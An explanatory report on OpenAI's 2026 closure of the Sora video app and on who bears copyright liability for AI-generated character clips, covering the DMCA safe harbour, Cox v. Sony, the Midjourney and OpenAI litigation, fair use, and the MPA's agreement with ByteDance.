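OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, a day after publishing its updated safety page for the app. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the API's closing date. The help page tells users how to export their videos but gives no reason for the decision.

Elsewhere, OpenAI gave computing power and priorities as its reasons for closing Sora. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, a spokesperson cited growing demand for computing and said the research team would work on simulating the physical world to help robots with practical tasks. Altman told employees that closing Sora would free resources for the next generation of AI models, according to a report by The Information cited in MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI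 Video App* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) describes an industry-wide shortage of processing power, which is consistent with this. The Decoder adds that OpenAI wanted to put more of its computing power into coding tools and business customers, much as its rival Anthropic had done.

Sora was also expensive. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that OpenAI spent $15 million a day on users' videos, and an executive who called this "completely unsustainable". Outside estimates vary widely, so the figure is weak evidence on its own. But Altman had described the same problem in the week of Rivkin's statement, when he said that advertising could not pay for all the videos people made as private jokes.

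None of these explanations involves copyright, and there is no good evidence that Rivkin's complaint led to the closure. It could have contributed indirectly if familiar characters made the app fun, because blocking them may have driven people away, and a less popular app is easier to close. But OpenAI's position on copyright had improved since October, because the largest copyright owner to complain had agreed in principle to a licence. If OpenAI had been closing Sora to placate the studios, it would also have had little reason to give up that deal.

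Disney's deal with OpenAI ended along with the app. OpenAI said the companies were winding down their partnership, Bloomberg Law reported. A Disney spokesperson told TheWrap that Disney respected OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business". People familiar with the matter said the companies had never completed the agreement and no money had changed hands, according to BusinessDay. The $1 billion therefore remained a plan, and the licensed characters probably never reached Sora's users.

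Disney kept looking for ways to use generative AI. In November 2026 it announced a partnership with the software company Adobe to develop what the companies called "artist-led" models tailored to Disney's properties (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*).

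## Who must prevent infringement under copyright law

US copyright law contains no general duty to filter users' requests. If Paramount had sued over one of the clips in which SpongeBob swears at a police officer and speeds off, it could not have won just by showing that OpenAI's guardrails were poor. It would have had to show that OpenAI unlawfully copied or showed SpongeBob, or that OpenAI was liable for a user who did. How much a company must prevent to avoid that liability depends largely on who made the clip.

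### From prompt to video

A user asks Sora for bodycam footage of SpongeBob at a traffic stop. The request does not infringe copyright, because copyright does not protect a name or the idea of a sponge at a traffic stop. Sora then generates the pictures and the voice, and OpenAI's servers store the file. If the character is recognisably SpongeBob, the file is a copy of a protected character and probably also an unauthorised derivative work.

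Whoever made that copy is a direct infringer unless fair use applies. Direct infringement does not require bad intent or even knowledge that the work belongs to someone else. If OpenAI made the clip, it does not matter that Paramount never objected beforehand, and OpenAI's efforts to block such clips would affect damages more than liability. Rivkin would then be right about who has to prevent infringement.

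OpenAI could reply that the user made the clip. US courts generally require volitional conduct for direct infringement, meaning the defendant itself must have done something that directly caused the copying, beyond running a system that others use to copy. The best-known appeal ruling on this, *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), concerned a cable company, Cablevision, whose customers could record programmes on its servers. The federal appeals court in New York held that the customer who pressed "record" made the copy, much as a copy shop's customer does when using the photocopier.

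Cablevision's customer, though, chose a particular programme for the machine to copy, whereas a Sora user supplied a sentence and OpenAI's model produced SpongeBob's shape, face and voice. Justice Antonin Scalia drew a similar distinction in his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). He contrasted a copy shop with a video-on-demand service, which also responds automatically to its customers but chooses the content it offers. Disney and Universal made the same argument in their complaint against Midjourney, calling its image generator a "virtual vending machine".

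OpenAI and the user might both be liable for the SpongeBob clip. The user contributed little besides the traffic stop, and Sora 2 generated the image of SpongeBob, so the protected part of the clip is hard to attribute to the user alone. OpenAI could argue that the clip did not exist until a user requested it and that nobody at the company chose SpongeBob. This argument is reasonable, and US courts have not settled it.

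A regional court in Munich accepted an argument of this kind in November 2025, in a case brought by the German music-rights society GEMA. It held OpenAI, rather than users, responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts, partly because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the model. The ruling concerned text, and as a German decision it does not bind American judges.

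### In the feed

The user then publishes the clip, and Sora streams it to strangers. That is a public performance, a separate use from making the copy. OpenAI has a better defence here, because the safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects companies that host what their users upload. The main conditions are these:

- The claim arises from storing material at a user's direction.
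- The company does not know of the infringing item or of facts that make the infringement obvious, or it removes the item promptly once it does.
- It does not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.
- It removes an item promptly when the owner sends a valid notice.
- It registers an agent to receive notices and has a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

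A company does not have to look for infringement to qualify for the safe harbor. In practice, copyright owners usually find the infringement and notify the company, an arrangement Rivkin rejected for Sora.

*Viacom v. YouTube* shows how much work this can leave to copyright owners. Viacom, which then owned SpongeBob through Nickelodeon, sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007 over clips that users had uploaded. In 2012 the New York appeals court held that general awareness of widespread infringement was not enough to remove YouTube's protection. YouTube had to know of specific infringing items or have deliberately avoided knowing about them. The court also held that YouTube could automatically suggest related videos without losing the safe harbour. The trial judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the companies settled in 2014.

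If the law treats Sora's feed like YouTube, Paramount has to report the traffic stop clip, and Disney's letter asking OpenAI to exclude everything Disney owned might not give OpenAI knowledge of any particular video. But YouTube's users uploaded their own files, while Sora's users published files that OpenAI's model had generated. The safe harbour covers storing a video at a user's direction, not generating it. OpenAI might therefore be protected for keeping the clip in the feed but not for making it, and removing it later would not undo the first copy.

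Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in 2011. Google itself had scanned millions of library books without asking copyright owners, and the settlement would have let Google sell access to many out-of-print books unless their owners objected. Chin thought it incongruous with the purpose of copyright to "place the onus on copyright owners" when Google had copied first, and he suggested that an opt-in agreement would address many of the objections.

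Chin's remark is close to what Disney told OpenAI, but he was deciding whether a class-action settlement was fair to absent authors, not whether Google had infringed. He ruled for Google on that question in 2013, finding that scanning the books for search and showing short snippets was fair use, which does not require the owner's permission. The appeals court agreed in 2015.

Chin's ruling is consistent with *Viacom* because Google itself chose to scan the books, whereas YouTube's users chose and uploaded the clips. Sora is hard to match to either case because the user chooses the character but OpenAI's system generates the video.

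### After a repost

If someone downloads the clip and posts it on X, that person makes and distributes a further copy. X can claim the safe harbour as usual because a user uploaded the file, and Paramount has to notify X. Paramount could still sue OpenAI for making the original, but OpenAI's liability for the repost would have to be secondary because OpenAI did not post it.

Secondary liability has two main forms. Contributory infringement means knowingly helping or encouraging someone else to infringe. It includes inducement, in which a company actively promotes its product for infringing uses. Vicarious infringement means profiting directly from someone else's infringement while having the right and ability to stop it, even without knowing about it. Both forms also matter for clips inside Sora if a court decides that the user made them.

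The Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability in March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*, which Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) counts among the top copyright rulings of the year's first half. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers they had repeatedly accused of pirating music, and a jury had awarded the companies $1 billion. The Court ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, not if it merely knew that some customers infringed. Intent here means that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

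This would help OpenAI considerably if the user made the SpongeBob clip. Sora had many lawful uses, so Paramount could hardly argue that the service was tailored to infringement. Paramount would need evidence that OpenAI encouraged people to make such clips. Altman's remarks about "interactive fan fiction" might count, but he made them while promising copyright owners more control, and a general wish for fans to enjoy characters is far from telling users to infringe.

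Vicarious liability survives *Cox* because the Supreme Court did not take up that part of the case. OpenAI could stop many infringing clips, as it showed when it tightened the guardrails. Paramount would have more trouble proving a direct financial benefit from an app that was free and lost money, though courts have accepted that infringing material can provide such a benefit if it draws customers.

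### Midjourney and the studios on *Cox*

The studios' case against Midjourney, in federal court in California, may be the first test of these arguments. In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory infringement claim, citing *Cox*. The studios replied that Midjourney was misreading the decision, which they say still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

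The studios seem right that *Cox* still allows inducement claims, but they have to show that Midjourney promoted infringement. An image generator is also only loosely similar to an internet provider. Cox carried files that its subscribers had found elsewhere, whereas Midjourney's system produces the picture. That difference helps the studios less with the claim Midjourney is challenging than with their separate claim of direct infringement, which would remain even if Midjourney won this motion.

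Midjourney's motion was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). On 29 September, a magistrate judge had approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. This material might also bear on who made the output, since it should show how many pictures of each character Midjourney used to train its models. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that the court also ordered the studios to produce some data on how they use AI.

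### Parody and fan works

Whoever made the traffic stop clip could still argue fair use, but the clip's brevity and humor give that argument only limited support. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court explained that a parody has a claim to borrow from a work because it comments on that work, while a satire that uses a familiar character to make fun of something else needs another justification for borrowing. In 1997 the federal appeals court in California applied this distinction to a book that retold the O.J. Simpson murder trial in the style of Dr. Seuss. The book mocked the trial more than it mocked *The Cat in the Hat*, and the court found fair use unlikely.

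A clip of SpongeBob abusing a policeman might be a joke about how wholesome SpongeBob is, or a joke about bodycam videos that uses SpongeBob because everybody knows him. Many Sora clips look more like the second kind.

The other factors are not much more favorable to fair use. SpongeBob is a highly creative work, and the clip copies his whole appearance. Barkin cites *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that the first factor is likely to weigh against fair use when a commercial use has much the same purpose as the original, unless the user has some other justification. Adding a police car does not by itself give a cartoon a new purpose if both versions are meant to entertain.

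Lemley told CNBC that losing control over what characters do and say would be a problem for their owners. Copyright recognises this harm only in part, because the market factor covers lost sales and licence fees. A clip of SpongeBob as Hitler would not count merely because it embarrassed Paramount. Disney's agreement to license characters for Sora gives owners a better argument, because it suggests that a market for such licences exists and that free clips could damage it.

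Copyright law has no special exemption for fan works, though few cases about them reach court. In 2017 a judge rejected a fair use defence by the makers of *Axanar*, a planned *Star Trek* fan film that had raised over $1 million from supporters. They then settled with Paramount and CBS.

The outcome may also depend on whose use the judge considers. A teenager who makes one parody for three friends has a fairly good case, but OpenAI's is weaker because it generates such clips by the million as part of its business, and it could not necessarily rely on the teenager's. In 1996 an appeals court held that a commercial copy shop could not defend selling course packs by pointing out that students used them to study.

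### The OpenAI litigation

No US court appears to have ruled on whether a Sora video infringed anyone's copyright. The nearest case against OpenAI concerns text. Authors, the New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, mainly over training. *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also argue that the models' output can infringe, which OpenAI denies.

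According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), the court refused to dismiss a claim that OpenAI directly infringed authors' books through ChatGPT's answers, because a reasonable jury could find some answers substantially similar to the books. That standard is easy to meet, and the ruling does not settle whether OpenAI or the user made the answers.

In a motion of 4 September 2026, quoted in MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026), OpenAI argued that at most 0.00007% of ChatGPT conversation logs reproduced text from the plaintiffs' books, typically a few dozen words. OpenAI can call that a rare malfunction. This defence would be harder to use for Sora, because the product was doing what the user wanted when it generated SpongeBob on request.

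The US government has sided with OpenAI on training. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the government wants courts to judge each use separately and to distinguish internal training from public output. A ruling for either side on training would not decide whether a particular clip, such as the SpongeBob one, infringes.

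Stein allowed 56 outside groups and individuals to file briefs, with 29 supporting the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and eight neither (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Much of Hollywood took part. SAG-AFTRA, the writers' guilds and WME backed the plaintiffs, while CAA joined a brief that formally sought no outcome but argued that training licences are workable. Midjourney and the video company Runway filed together for OpenAI, arguing that the public benefits of training favour fair use (PayAuthors, 2026, *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases*).

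*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) and *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft* (Fischer, 2026) name many filers, but not the MPA. Neither article claims to name everyone, so this does not rule out an MPA brief. Not filing would fit the association's earlier caution about training. The final briefs were due on 6 November, with oral argument to follow.

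### Seedance and the agreement with ByteDance

While these cases were pending, the MPA had the same dispute with another company. In February 2026 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, released Seedance 2.0, a video generator that users soon used to make videos of famous actors and characters. Disney and Paramount sent cease-and-desist letters within days. On 16 February ByteDance promised stronger safeguards.

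The MPA sent its own letter four days later, complaining about SpongeBob again and about a copied scene from Netflix's *Stranger Things*. Karyn Temple, the association's global general counsel, wrote that "ByteDance is engaged in pervasive and widespread infringement" and must stop immediately (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *Hollywood strikes copyright deal with ByteDance over AI tools*). Unlike Rivkin in October, Temple plainly accused the company itself of infringing, and the letter also objected to training on members' work.

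The two sides announced a memorandum of understanding on 17 August 2026, covering Seedance and ByteDance's image generator, Seedream. World IP Review's *Hollywood studios group signs AI deal with ByteDance* calls it the first of its kind. ByteDance had by then released new versions of both tools, and the companies said these reflected its "continued advances in IP protections". Rivkin said the agreement reinforced the association's commitment to protecting creative content.

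According to the public statements, ByteDance is responsible for strengthening safeguards. The statements give the studios no specific task beyond continued collaboration, and they do not say whether owners must supply lists of characters, report clips that get through, or wait a set time before suing. They also do not mention an opt-in rule, a required error rate for ByteDance's filters, or a penalty for missing it. Sunil quotes Rogovin, ByteDance's general counsel, describing the memorandum as a "framework for continued collaboration", which could include many notices from the studios.

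The MPA got ByteDance to accept publicly that it should build protections into its product, which OpenAI had never publicly accepted. But ByteDance did not admit infringement, and its promise of better safeguards fits either side's view of who makes the clip.
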